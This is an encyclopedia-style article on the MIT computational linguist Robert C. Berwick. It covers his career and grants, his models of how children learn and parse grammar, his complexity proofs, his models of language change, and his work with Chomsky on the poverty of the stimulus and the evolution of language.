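# Robert C. Berwick: computational linguist at MIT and collaborator of Noam Chomsky

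## Who is Robert Berwick, and what has his career at MIT been?

Robert C. Berwick is a computational linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He trained as a computer scientist, but for more than four decades he has worked within the research program of Noam Chomsky, the linguist who from the 1950s onward recast the study of grammar as the study of what a speaker knows. General readers mostly know Berwick from *Why Only Us* (2016), the book on the evolution of language that he wrote with Chomsky. Computer scientists are more likely to know his early work on how a machine or a child could learn a grammar, or his later criticism of neural networks. CSAuthors' *Robert C. Berwick*, a bibliography of his computer science papers, includes *The Failure of Deep Neural Networks to Capture Human Language's Cognitive Core* (2021).

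### Four ideas and one sentence

Berwick's work leans on four ideas, and a single sentence is enough to explain them: "The dog that chased the cats is barking."

Chomsky founded generative grammar, which describes a speaker's knowledge of language as a finite system of rules that produces unboundedly many sentences. A toy system needs only three rules. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, here "is barking". A noun phrase can be "the" plus a noun. A noun phrase can also be a smaller noun phrase followed by "that", a verb and another noun phrase. This last rule can apply to its own output, producing "the dog that chased the cats", "the dog that chased the cats that stole the fish", and so on, so there is no longest sentence.

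The rules also group the words. "The cats" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "the dog that chased the cats", which is the subject of the sentence. Linguists call this nested grouping hierarchical structure, as opposed to the order of the words. English grammar depends on this structure. The verb is "is" and not "are", even though the plural "cats" comes right before it, because the verb agrees with "dog", the main noun of the subject.

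A child who hears the sentence could in principle infer the wrong rule, such as "make the verb agree with the second word", which also fits this example. Chomsky argues that children avoid such rules because universal grammar, the inborn part of the capacity for language, limits the grammars they can acquire. This is the contentious idea of the four. Nobody doubts that a child is born with something that a cat lacks, but people disagree about how much of it is specific to language, and how much a general-purpose learner could work out just from hearing people talk.

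A parser is a procedure that recovers the structure of a sentence from its string of words. Reading the example from left to right, it must leave the subject open when it reaches "that", keep "the dog" in memory past "the cats", and then connect "the dog" to "is". The grammar defines which groupings are legal, but not how to find them or how much time and memory the search will take. A computer scientist can help a linguist with those questions.

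### Training

Berwick studied applied mathematics at Harvard, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science and artificial intelligence at MIT, according to *Robert C. Berwick*, a biographical note from the Italian arts foundation Fondazione Prada. The earliest paper in his CSAuthors bibliography, *Learning Structural Descriptions of Grammar Rules from Examples*, appeared at the 1979 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *Computational Analogues of Constraints on Grammars* followed at the 1980 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, under the name of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In 1982 Berwick wrote up the laboratory's research for SIGART, the newsletter of an American special interest group on AI. As a graduate student among people who built AI programs, he chose to work on the restrictions that linguists had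 proposed for human grammars.

Berwick finished his doctorate at MIT in 1982. MIT's library record for his thesis, *Locality principles and the acquisition of syntactic knowledge*, gives the department as Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) and the adviser as Noam Chomsky, who taught in a different department. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whose doctorate, also lists Chomsky as the adviser in its entry *Robert Cregar Berwick*. The thesis covers how restrictions on the reach of grammatical rules bear on a child's learning of syntax, and is about 450 leaves long with the bibliography.

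### Posts and projects

According to his biography at the École normale supérieure in Paris, Berwick has been on the MIT faculty since his doctorate there and is a professor of computational linguistics in both Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

His early grants followed directly from the thesis. Neurotree, an online academic family tree that also reproduces grant records, lists two awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) starting in 1986. One, for a project called "Learnability and Parsability", ran until 1989. The other, a Presidential Young Investigator Award for early-career researchers, ran until 1992.

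That year the NSF gave MIT $3 million to bring high-performance computing to the study of how people learn and how computers could learn. Berwick had led MIT's bid with Tomaso Poggio, who works on the computational theory of vision and learning. MIT News' *NSF Funds New Learning Center* announced the two as co-directors of the new Center for Biological and Computational Learning, which replaced an older center for biological information processing. Berwick helped run the new center for more than fifteen years.

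The NSF project behind the center, High Performance Computing for Learning, lasted until 1999. Neurotree's copy of the award names nine investigators, including Berwick, Poggio, Michael Jordan, later one of the best-known figures in machine learning, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, Patrick Winston of the AI Laboratory, and Kenneth Wexler, who studies how children acquire grammar. They planned to write new algorithms for a broad class of learning and optimization problems and test them on custom chips and on the CM-5, a supercomputer with many parallel processors. They then planned to use the results to change the CM-5's operating system and architecture, with one of the machine's main architects taking part. They justified the funding on the grounds that learning problems overlap with nearly all of the federal computing program's "Grand Challenges."

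Very little of that plan is about language, but it matters for Berwick's later work because it shows he was closely involved in machine learning during the 1990s, when statistical methods were taking over the field. When he argues against treating a statistical language model (a system that learns from text how probable words or symbols are in context) as an account of human language, he is criticizing methods he has some experience with. The grant lists nine people, so it is weak evidence of how much of the computing he did himself.

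A smaller NSF grant, for a two-day workshop between 1993 and 1995, gives a better idea of how he saw his own position. Its premise was that linguistics describes the data structures of language and computer science describes the algorithms that operate on them. According to the proposal, the two fields had failed to combine, and by some estimates practical language systems "lag behind linguistic theory by 5-10 years". That estimate has held up poorly, because the systems that came to dominate language processing mostly did so without catching up on linguistic theory. This is a large part of what Berwick has argued about since.

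Two more grants began in 1998. One, with Poggio, Jordan and Federico Girosi, was for a computer interface that could recognize people, estimate their gestures and answer through a photorealistic synthetic face. The other funded a study with Sanjoy Mitter and John Tsitsiklis of MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS) on how intelligent systems might build abstract objects in stages from simpler ones, in speech, language, perception and control. This seems to be the first formal sign of his link with LIDS, where he was later based.

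From 2002 to 2005 he returned to studying how children learn language, this time with the psychologist Jesse Snedeker. A child who has watched a few things break soon infers that the verb "break" can take an object, as in "John broke the glass". Berwick and Snedeker proposed that children learn this through Bayesian inference, updating the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in, and that the evidence combines the syntax of the utterance with the scene in front of the child. They planned to build a computer model that would learn verbs from very few pairs of scenes and utterances, then teach invented verbs to children and adults to see which cues people use. Although he belongs to Chomsky's camp, Berwick has been happy to use statistics in a theory of learning, provided that the theory also includes grammatical structure.

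His publications cover a wider range of subjects than his grants. His MIT page *Journals & Book chapters* includes a 2004 chapter on controlling unmanned aircraft in ordinary language, a 2011 system for analyzing images of the retina, and a 2013 law review article that used algorithms to work out which judges had written unsigned opinions. He also took some part in running the university, and The Tech's *Current members of the MIT Faculty Newsletter editorial board* (2012) listed him in April 2012.

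### Present status and awards

Berwick may count as retired, depending on the definition, but MIT does not call him emeritus. In July 2026 the MIT EECS directory gave his title as Professor of Computer Science and Engineering and Computational Linguistics, with the label "Post-Tenure". MIT's *Institute for Data, Systems, and Society*, a section of the university catalog, gives him the same title and does not include him in its separate list of emeritus professors. In September 2026 MIT LIDS's *Faculty and PIs* still listed him simply as "Professor" among the faculty who do most of their research in the laboratory, while marking two of his colleagues as emeritus.

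"Post-tenure" seems to be a stage between full-time service and full retirement. In 2013 MIT published a colleague's account of moving to a status then called "Professor without Tenure, Retired", in which the colleague would give up full-time service but keep a small lab and continue supervising a graduate student. "Post-tenure" is probably a newer name for the same arrangement. Berwick has kept publishing, and his most recent paper in the CSAuthors bibliography, on the mathematics of syntax, is from July 2025.

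Besides the Young Investigator award, he has received a Guggenheim Fellowship and the Edgerton Faculty Achievement Award, which Fondazione Prada describes as MIT's highest award for junior faculty. The foundation also mentions an award from the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Culture. *Robert Berwick*, his contributor's note in the science review Inference, lists the other three awards but not the Vatican's.

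### Students

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists nine doctoral students for Berwick, all at MIT, between 1987 and 2000. Several became well known, and not all of them stayed close to Chomsky.

Charles Yang (2000), at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how children acquire language and how languages change. He was a co-author, with Berwick and Chomsky, of a 2014 article on the evolution of language. Sandiway Fong (1991) built parsers on Chomskyan principles and became one of Berwick's most regular collaborators. Their joint work includes a 1995 chapter on parsing English and Japanese with a single set of principles and a 2018 article on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

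Bonnie Dorr (1990) went into machine translation, where she worked on cases in which two languages express the same meaning in different grammatical forms. Jeffrey Siskind (1992) took up a problem that Berwick, his teacher, had addressed in a 1983 paper on learning word meanings from examples. Siskind modeled how a child could work out a word's meaning by comparing the situations in which people use it, and later moved into computer vision. Edward Barton (1987) and Eric Ristad (1990) wrote a book with Berwick on how hard grammars are to compute with.

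### Main books

Berwick's first four books came out between 1984 and 1991 and covered learning, parsing and computational complexity. The others date from 2012 onward, and Chomsky co-wrote two of them. The Italian book site Il Libraio highlights the 1985 and 1987 titles on its author page, *Robert C. Berwick*, and the Australian bookseller Abbey's gives details of the two volumes he edited for Oxford University Press. *Rich Languages from Poor Inputs* shares its name with a three-day workshop he ran on an NSF grant in 2009–2010 to bring together teachers and researchers on language development.

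- 1984: *The Grammatical Basis of Linguistic Performance*, with Amy Weinberg
- 1985: *The Acquisition of Syntactic Knowledge*
- 1987: *Computational Complexity and Natural Language*, with G. Edward Barton and Eric Ristad
- 1991: *Principle-Based Parsing*, as editor, with Steven Abney and Carol Tenny
- 2012: *Rich Languages from Poor Inputs*, as editor, with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini
- 2016: *Why Only Us*, with Noam Chomsky
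- 2019: *Minimalist Parsing*, as editor, with Edward Stabler
- 2025: *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, with Matilde Marcolli and Noam Chomsky (Merge is Chomsky's name for the operation that combines two syntactic objects into one unordered set)

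## What did his early work say about how grammar is learned and parsed?

Parents rarely tell a small child that a sentence is ungrammatical. Berwick held that any theory of learning must therefore assume that the learner hears correct sentences and that nobody points out the incorrect ones. This condition is demanding because, as E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967, a learner can learn almost any language from correct and incorrect sentences labeled as such, but far fewer from correct sentences alone.

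### A program that learns rules

Berwick's *Computational Analogues of Constraints on Grammars* (1980) described a program that learned some English under this condition. He developed it further in his 1982 thesis and in *The Acquisition of Syntactic Knowledge* (1985).

He started from Parsifal, a parser for English by Mitchell Marcus, who was also at MIT. Parsifal reads a sentence from left to right and never undoes a parsing decision. It keeps unfinished phrases on a stack and the next words or completed phrases in a three-cell buffer. Marcus had written its grammar rules by hand, each pairing a pattern with an action. Berwick removed the rules to see whether a program could recover them from example sentences.

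The program could still tell nouns from verbs, and it kept a template for phrases that linguists call X-bar theory. Under the template, every phrase has a head of its own kind, such as the noun in a noun phrase, with optional material on either side. The template doesn't fix the order. If noun phrases are the only other phrases the program knows, a verb phrase can be a noun phrase and then a verb, a verb and then a noun phrase, or a verb between two noun phrases. "John kissed Mary" shows that the verb comes first, because "John" is already the subject and only "Mary" is left, after the verb.

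The rules that build the tree take more work. For each sentence the program goes through these steps:

1. Parse the sentence with the existing rules. If this succeeds, learn nothing and read the next sentence.
2. If no rule applies at some point, take the situation there (the buffer, the nearest part of the tree and the current position in the phrase) as the pattern for a new rule.
3. Look for an action that lets the parse continue. The program can attach the first item in the buffer to the current phrase, switch the first two items, insert one of a few specific words, or insert a trace, which is a silent placeholder for a phrase that has moved elsewhere.
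4. If an action works, save it with the pattern as a new rule. If none does, skip the phrase if it is optional, and otherwise drop the sentence.

Suppose the program can already parse "John did kiss Mary" and now reads "Did John kiss Mary?" The rules active at the start of a sentence need a noun phrase followed by a verb, but the buffer begins with the verb "did" followed by "John", so the parse stops. The program tries to attach "did" as the subject, which fails because a subject has to be a noun phrase. It then switches the first two items, so the buffer begins "John did" and an existing rule applies. The program saves the switch with the pattern that led to it, and records the switch in the tree to keep the question distinct from the statement.

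The program can learn a rule from one example because there are few possible reasons for a parse to fail. Marcus had conjectured that a parser for English never has to undo anything if it can look a short way ahead. If he was right, everything the program has built so far is correct, and the missing rule belongs exactly where the parse stopped. A rule's pattern covers five items at most, so the number of possible rules is finite. The program also may not invent a second rule to make the first one work, so it ignores sentences far beyond its current level.

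The program learned many of Marcus's core rules from sentences with at most two levels of embedding. These rules covered simple statements, much of the auxiliary verb system, simple passives, commands, and questions such as "Who did John kiss?" The program could not learn rules in which the movement of question words interacts with other movement, because it had one mechanism for all movement, whereas Parsifal had two.

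Ambiguity was a bigger problem. "Have the students take the exam" and "Have the students taken the exam?" begin with the same three words, and Parsifal had special rules that used later words to choose between such readings. The program did not learn those rules. It also could not reanalyze a sentence that it had initially parsed wrongly, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", so it could not learn that the sentence is grammatical.

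Berwick's 1980 list of what the program learned does not include coordination. The template has no obvious place for it, since "John and Mary" seems to have two heads of equal rank. Grammars written by hand also failed to cover some coordinated phrases. Osborne reported in *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars* (1994) that one of the largest grammars of English could parse "all abbeys and all abbots" but not "all abbeys and an abbot".

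Berwick's program relied heavily on what was built into it, which affects what we can conclude from it about children. Marcus designed his parser for English, and Berwick acknowledged that its step-by-step character might reflect English in particular. He also noticed that the limits on his program closely matched limits that linguists had proposed for grammars, but he warned that this might not explain anything, because the program might only restate those limits in computational terms.

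### The Subset Principle

A learner who never hears corrections has to be careful not to guess too wide a language. Suppose a narrow language has two sentences, "she sleeps" and "she eats", and a wide one also allows "sleeps" and "eats", because its speakers can leave out the subject. If a child among speakers of the narrow language guesses the wide one, every sentence she hears fits her guess, so she may go on leaving out subjects for life. A child who hears the wide language but guesses the narrow one will learn that she was wrong the first time someone says "sleeps".

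Berwick's 1985 book generalized this into the Subset Principle. A learner who hears only correct sentences should guess the narrowest language that fits them, because no later sentence can show that a guess is too broad.

The English passive is a more realistic case. A child who hears "The man was kissed" and "The man was talked about" could easily form a rule that also allows "The man was talked to Mary about". In *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar* (1985), Berwick and Weinberg wrote that children never form such a rule. They argued that inborn principles exclude the bad sentence, so the child does not have to learn the restriction.

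The Subset Principle is hard to apply. Real languages have infinitely many sentences, so a child cannot compare two languages by listing the sentences in each. Even for context-free grammars, a fairly simple class, no general procedure can decide whether one language includes another. The child would probably need an inborn order for trying the options. Speech errors are also a risk, since hearing one stray "sleeps" could lead her to adopt the wide language, and she could not then return to the narrower one.

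The principle also assumes that the learner doesn't track how often different kinds of sentences occur. If speakers of the wide language leave out the subject half the time, a thousand sentences in a row with subjects are very good evidence for the narrow one. A learner who had wrongly guessed the wide language could therefore discover the mistake from the whole sample, even though each sentence is possible in both languages.

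### Transformations in a working parser

Berwick's program puts traces in its trees, so he was assuming that a parser can use the structures of transformational grammar, the version of generative grammar in which rules move phrases from one position to another. Many psychologists doubted this. Experimenters had tested whether sentences with more transformations take longer to understand, and the results were usually taken to show that listeners recover the structures but do not carry out the transformations. Berwick and Weinberg (1983) disputed this interpretation in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, describing a parser that follows the transformational rules quite directly and still predicts the experimental results.

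Their book *The Grammatical Basis of Linguistic Performance* (1984) argued that government-binding theory, Chomsky's framework at the time, was a good foundation for both parsing and learning. Its main example was a limit on how far phrases can move.

English speakers accept "What did John say that Mary ate?" but not "What did John deny the claim that Mary ate?" In both, "what" starts as the object of "ate" and moves to the front. Under Chomsky's Subjacency condition, a phrase moving in a single step may cross at most one boundary of certain kinds, such as the edge of a clause or a noun phrase. In the first sentence "what" can stop at the edge of the inner clause and then move on, but in the second the noun phrase that begins with "the claim" adds another boundary.

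A parser that has just reached "ate" has to decide immediately whether to insert a trace, because "Mary ate" is also complete without an object. The decision depends on whether an earlier question word has yet to be assigned a place in the sentence. If that word could be any distance back, with nothing in between to signal it, the parser might have to search an unlimited amount of structure. But if the word has to stop at the edge of each clause, it leaves a trace there, which the parser can find nearby. Berwick and Weinberg concluded that Subjacency helps to guarantee efficient parsing and also makes learning easier.

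I think the argument is good but does not single out Subjacency. Generalized phrase structure grammar (GPSG), a rival theory without transformations, passes a record of the missing phrase from each part of the tree to the next. This also gives the parser local evidence, without limiting the distance between the gap and the phrase that fills it.

Edward Stabler, who much later edited *Minimalist Parsing* with Berwick, published a different objection. He argued that linguists prefer the simplest grammar that covers the facts, and that simplicity in this sense has nothing to do with psychology. In his view, it would be puzzling if such a grammar fit a good model of the listener, and the better the fit, the more it would need explaining. He also asked why a parser that can do without one of the theory's levels of structure should need the others.

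Berwick and Weinberg replied that linguists value simple rules because children can learn them from simple data. Grammars chosen for this reason are already psychological, and the natural first guess is that people use the same stored grammar for learning and parsing. They thought anyone who proposes two separate stores should supply the evidence. They also argued that a parser loses very little by skipping the level before movement, because traces already record where each phrase came from. It cannot skip the level with the traces, because it needs them to match phrases with verbs.

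This is a reasonable defense of simple rules for English or Italian, but a weaker one for universal grammar, which by hypothesis no child has to learn. Stabler had pointed out that linguists want universal grammar to be elegant too. Berwick and Weinberg replied with Chomsky's remark that an inelegant universal grammar might be just as restrictive, which more or less grants Stabler's point. The single store is also only a working assumption, as they said themselves.

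### Grammars that are too hard to parse

Supporters of GPSG also argued that their theory allowed efficient parsing. It generates only context-free languages, and for any fixed context-free grammar a computer can parse a sentence in time proportional to the cube of its length. Berwick and his students Barton and Ristad did not find this argument conclusive, and in *Computational Complexity and Natural Language* (1987) they examined how much computation parsing can require under different grammar formalisms.

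They relied mainly on NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists widely conjectured that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly.

In *Computational Complexity and Lexical-Functional Grammar*, Berwick (1982) proved that parsing is NP-hard for lexical-functional grammar, a theory by Joan Bresnan and Ronald Kaplan. He did this by translating Boolean satisfiability, a problem already known to be hard, into a question about sentences. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as "(x or y) and (not-x or z)" true.

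In outline, the formula becomes a sentence with one phrase for each bracket and one word for each variable. Every word is ambiguous between "true" and "false", much as "sheep" is ambiguous between singular and plural. An agreement rule requires all copies of x to have the same reading, and a phrase is grammatical only if its bracket is true. The whole sentence is then grammatical exactly when the formula has a solution, as it does in this example with x and z both true. A parser that could always recognize grammatical sentences quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Checking every combination of values is impractical, since 50 variables already give more than a quadrillion.

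In *GPSG-Recognition Is NP-Hard*, Ristad (1985) used a version of the same problem to prove that context-free power does not make GPSG easy to parse. In *On the Complexity of ID/LP Parsing*, Barton (1984) studied grammars that state what a phrase contains separately from the order of its parts. He showed that the running time of Stuart Shieber's method for parsing directly with such grammars grows exponentially with the size of the grammar in the worst case.

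People understand most sentences almost instantly, so results like these suggest that the formalism is missing something. Human languages may never contain the hard cases, in which case the theory should explain why. For example, the satisfiability construction needs agreement between any number of words at any distance, and a locality condition might block it. Or people may fail on the hard cases too, and the theory should explain when they fail.

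The proofs about GPSG and Barton's grammars let the grammar grow along with the problem, and an obvious objection is that a speaker has a single grammar of fixed size. Berwick and Weinberg had already responded to this objection in their exchange with Stabler. Compiling a GPSG grammar into ordinary context-free rules produces an enormous list, and the parser has to consider all of it even for a simple sentence, which adds work that the cubic formula doesn't show.

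The method is harder to use for choosing between theories. In *Computational Consequences of Agreement and Ambiguity in Natural Language*, Ristad and Berwick argued that agreement and ambiguous words are enough to make parsing hard under any theory. Every serious grammar of English has both, so a hardness proof alone is a weak argument for Chomsky's approach over its rivals.

### Learning as a Markov chain

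In the 1990s Berwick returned to the study of language learning with Partha Niyogi, who later taught at the University of Chicago. By then many linguists described universal grammar as a fixed set of principles with a number of parameters, or switches, that a child sets from experience. A switch might determine whether verbs come before or after their objects. A finite number of switches allows only a finite number of grammars, but Niyogi and Berwick (1994) pointed out that it also matters how many sentences a child needs to find the right one, since a child could not use a method that required a billion.

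They studied a method by Edward Gibson and Kenneth Wexler in which a child keeps one grammar in mind at a time. If it can parse the next sentence, she keeps it. If not, she picks one switch at random and flips it only if the new grammar can parse that sentence. Her next step depends only on her current grammar and the next sentence, so her progress is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that don't depend on earlier states.

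Gibson and Wexler's example has three switches and eight grammars. Suppose the adults speak a language like English, with 12 equally common sentence patterns, and the child starts with object-verb-subject order. Two of the 12 patterns fit subject-object-verb order but not her current grammar, and she has a one in three chance of picking the right switch, so the probability that she moves to that order is 2/12 × 1/3, or 1/18. Berwick and Niyogi (1996), in *Learning from Triggers*, calculated all such probabilities and found a mistake in the earlier analysis. Gibson and Wexler had treated a starting point as safe if some path led from it to the right grammar, but another path may lead to a grammar that the child can never leave. The child in this example gets stuck in such a grammar with a probability that the article gives as 0.4 in one place and 0.33 in another. Of the 56 combinations of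 a starting grammar and a different target, 12 carry a risk of permanent failure, twice as many as Gibson and Wexler had listed.

When learning succeeds, the child needs an average of only 35 sentences if all patterns are equally common. She needs even fewer if she flips a switch without checking that the new grammar can parse the sentence, and she then never gets permanently stuck. Berwick and Niyogi acknowledged that the gain in speed might be peculiar to this example. They also left open how the number of sentences grows with the number of switches, which seems to me the more important question, since 30 switches would give over a billion grammars.

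### Language change

If children always learned their parents' grammar perfectly, languages would never change. In *The Logical Problem of Language Change* (1995), Niyogi and Berwick modeled how imperfect learning changes a language. They calculated what share of children ends up with each grammar, had those children produce the sentences the next generation learns from, and repeated the calculation. The model is a dynamical system, a rule that takes the mix of grammars in one generation to the mix in the next.

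In *Two eras in learning theory*, Niyogi and Berwick give a simple case with two competing grammars. Let x be the share of people with grammar 1, and let a and b be the shares of ambiguous sentences, which fit both grammars, in the speech of people with grammar 1 and grammar 2. For a variety of learning methods the share in the next generation is

x′ = (1 − a)x / [(1 − a)x + (1 − b)(1 − x)]

Children learn nothing from ambiguous sentences about which grammar to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of people have grammar 1, but only 20% of their sentences are unambiguous, against 40% for grammar 2. The ratio of grammar 1 to grammar 2 then halves every generation. Grammar 1 still has 98% of the population after one generation, 76% after five, and 9% after ten. The language changes slowly at first, then quickly. If usage drifts until grammar 1 has the larger share of unambiguous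 sentences, grammar 1 spreads instead, so a small change in how people talk can reverse the outcome.

Models like this can be checked against history, and the first ones were wrong. In the 1995 simulations with Gibson and Wexler's method, languages without the verb-second rule (which puts the verb in second position, as in German) tended to acquire it, and the English-like language almost disappeared within 30 generations. Real English and French lost the rule, so Niyogi and Berwick concluded that at least one of their assumptions was false. They did somewhat better with a different set of five switches for Old French. When 10% of the sentences came from Modern French, 22% of children lost the verb-second rule in one generation, but the population then stopped changing before it reached Modern French.

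Classical Portuguese allowed both "Paulo a ama" and "Paulo ama-a" for "Paulo loves her", while modern European Portuguese allows only "Paulo ama-a". In *Populations of Learners*, Niyogi and Berwick modeled a child who picks whichever grammar makes the sentences she has heard most probable. In the simplest version, she chooses the narrower, European grammar whenever she has not heard "Paulo a ama", so she follows the Subset Principle without being given it as a rule. Even so, the classical grammar survives if children of purely classical speakers would hear "Paulo a ama" more than once on average while learning. The population then settles into a stable mix of the two grammars.

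In *The proper treatment of language acquisition and change in a population setting*, Niyogi and Berwick (2009) compared their approach with iterated learning, in which each child learns from a single grammar. They proved that iterated learning allows only linear dynamics and so cannot produce sudden shifts. If a child can hear several grammars, for example from two parents, the dynamics become nonlinear and a small difference can shift the whole population. The model with several grammars also fitted the history of Middle English better.

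It is unclear whether children's mistakes drive language change. In *How individuals change language*, Blythe and Croft (2021) compared several accounts with the recorded history of words like "the" and "a" in many languages. They found very weak support for accounts that rely mainly on childhood errors, and more for those in which people keep adjusting their speech throughout life. Niyogi and Berwick's basic model assumes that adults never change their grammar, although they said that one could drop this assumption.

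## What have Berwick and Chomsky argued together?

In Berwick and Niyogi's learning models, the child starts with a short list of possible grammars and has to find the right one. Berwick and Chomsky have defended the idea that children are born with such limits on possible grammars. They have also proposed how the capacity for language evolved and worked with a mathematician to describe its central operation as an algebra.

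### Eagles that fly

English speakers know that "Can eagles that fly eat?" is about whether eagles that fly can eat, not whether eagles that can fly eat, although the second question would be sensible and "fly" is closer to "can" than "eat" is. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Chomsky, Pietroski and Beracah Yankama of MIT asked how children come to know this.

Chomsky had presented the problem decades earlier as a choice between two rules for making questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "is", to the front. The other moves the auxiliary that follows the subject. Both turn "The man is here" into "Is the man here?", so a child can't tell from simple questions which rule is right. But the first rule would also turn "Eagles that can fly eat" into "Can eagles that fly eat?", where speakers connect "can" with "eat", not "fly". The second rule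 is structure-dependent, which means that it refers to phrases, not only to word order.

Speakers follow the structure even when the result makes little sense. English speakers can only understand "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" as the strange question of whether somebody kept a hiker who lost walking in circles, not as the more reasonable question of whether a hiker who was lost kept walking in circles.

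Children hear only correct sentences, as Berwick's Subset Principle assumes, and nobody tells them which meanings a sentence cannot have. Berwick and Chomsky concluded that children consider only structure-dependent rules from the start. They compared this with an experiment on young bees that had foraged only in the late afternoon. On their first cloudy morning, the bees still found the food and danced the correct directions for the hive, so they must have had some inborn knowledge of how the sun moves. The experimenters controlled what the bees saw, but nobody can control what children hear in the same way, so the argument about language depends on estimates of what children hear and how much a good learner could learn from it.

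The authors' own explanation uses Merge, which can apply to a part of a structure it has already built. "Can" first merges next to "eat" and then again at the front, giving "can [eagles that fly] can eat". Speakers pronounce the copy at the front and interpret the other one. Merge alone would also allow "can" to move out of "that can fly", so the authors added two principles to rule this out. The auxiliary that moves must be the one structurally closest to the front, and nothing can move out of a relative clause inside a subject. They left open whether these principles are specific to language or follow from efficient computation.

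### Learners without universal grammar

By 2011 several researchers had written programs that seemed to learn such questions from examples, with no built-in grammar. Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud's program treats two strings of words as interchangeable in every sentence if they can replace each other in one. Given "The man died" and "The man who is hungry died", it treats "the man" and "the man who is hungry" as interchangeable. It can then derive "Are men who are tall happy?" without having been given a question like it.

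Berwick and colleagues replied that the assumption fails almost immediately in English. Given "Eagles eat" and "Eagles eat apples", the program would treat "eat" and "eat apples" as interchangeable and therefore accept "Eagles eat apples apples". Clark and Eyraud had already admitted that the grammars from their toy examples allowed far too much.

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier took a Bayesian approach. Their program scored grammars on how simple they were and how well they fitted transcripts of adults talking to children. Grammars with nested phrases scored better than simpler kinds, and the best ones could parse questions such as "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", although the transcripts contained no such questions.

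Berwick and colleagues welcomed this result but thought it answered a different question. A child could know that sentences consist of phrases and still make questions by moving the first auxiliary. To settle the matter, the program would have to choose between structure-dependent rules and rules that ignore structure. The researchers didn't run this test, so they didn't show that a Bayesian learner would fail, and they called the outcome an open question. Adding rules would make the grammar shorter, which raises its score, but might also let in bad sentences, which lowers it.

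Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen used much simpler statistics. One of their programs counted how often each pair of words occurred in speech to children. It then used the counts to choose between sentences like "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", and was right 96% of the time. Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues worked out why. "Who is" is very common at the start of ordinary questions, where "who" has a different job, and the program was benefiting from the coincidence. Kam's group gave "who" and "that" separate labels when they introduced relative clauses, and the program did much worse. Berwick and colleagues repeated these experiments and extended them to counts of three words in a row:

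| Program and test sentences | Correct, ordinary words | Correct, separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, Reali and Christiansen's sentences | 96% | 69% |
| Word pairs, Kam and colleagues' sentences | 87% | 20% |
| Word triples, Reali and Christiansen's sentences | 95% | 74% |

The drop to 20% is the most damaging result because Kam's sentences were more varied. On Reali and Christiansen's own sentences, the programs still chose the right version at least four times as often as the wrong one, and favored neither version in the rest.

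Reali and Christiansen had also trained small neural networks to predict the next part of speech. Given the categories for "Is the boy who", the networks predicted a verb much more strongly than an adjective. Berwick and colleagues trained their own copies and got average activations of 0.184 for a verb and 0.055 for an adjective. When they gave the networks only the category for "who", the averages were almost the same, at 0.173 and 0.055. The networks had mostly learned that verbs often follow pronouns.

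Defenders of these programs have several answers. Kam and colleagues themselves suggested that the two uses of "who" might help real children, who hear the same word in both. Perfors and colleagues doubted that rules that move words are the right way to describe questions, and Clark and Eyraud argued that two sentences can be related in meaning without any grammatical rule connecting them. The failure of three small programs is also limited evidence. Berwick and colleagues acknowledged that a skeptic could accuse them of overstating what speakers know or underestimating general-purpose learning.

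In *Poverty of the stimulus* (2012), a blogger on mathematical linguistics found their argument informal but largely correct. A critic in LINGUIST List's *Remarks by Noam Chomsky in London* (2011) said the article, like Chomsky's recent talks, showed a "steadfast refusal to engage". That seems harsh, since the authors reran their rivals' experiments with materials the rivals had supplied.

### A recent origin for language

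If children are born with limits on grammar, those limits must have evolved. This was hard to imagine in the 1950s, when Chomsky needed 26 detailed rules for a fragment of English. In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky argued that Merge makes it much easier to explain how the limits evolved.

Berwick and Chomsky start by narrowing down what needs explaining. Speech and hearing have close parallels in other animals, and people who sign have full languages without speech. Other animals lack a way to build unlimited hierarchical structure, which Merge provides. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which Berwick and Chomsky co-authored, gives a shorter version of the argument and a simple example. Merge combines "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then combines that with "ate" to give {ate, {the, apples}}.

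Merge also needs something to combine. Berwick and Chomsky think the concepts behind human words are unique to our species too, and they say nobody knows where those concepts came from. This is a large gap in a theory of how language began.

Their next premise is that a single operation, Merge, both builds phrases and moves them. Merge can combine "what" with the whole structure {boys, {eat, what}}, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Deleting the lower copy gives "what boys eat", as in "Guess what boys eat". Older theories needed a separate rule for movement.

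Berwick and Chomsky then argue that an operation like Merge can't exist in part. If our ancestors had first had a language with sentences of at most seven words, they would have needed the same operation to reach unlimited sentences as if they had started from nothing, so the short-sentence stage does not help explain it. Berwick and Chomsky think the simplest assumption is that Merge appeared suddenly through a minor mutation.

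Berwick and Chomsky date the origin of language to between 200,000 years ago, when anatomically modern humans appeared in Africa, and 60,000 years ago, when some of them left. It probably happened before 80,000 years ago, the approximate age of geometric engravings from Blombos Cave in South Africa. This allows roughly 5,000 to 6,000 generations for the change to appear and spread. The later limit is well supported. Children of any ancestry can learn any language, which suggests that the capacity is older than the spread of humans around the world. The earlier limit is much weaker. It depends on the assumption that people with language would have left symbolic objects behind, and Bolhuis and colleagues accept that this evidence is "necessarily quite indirect".

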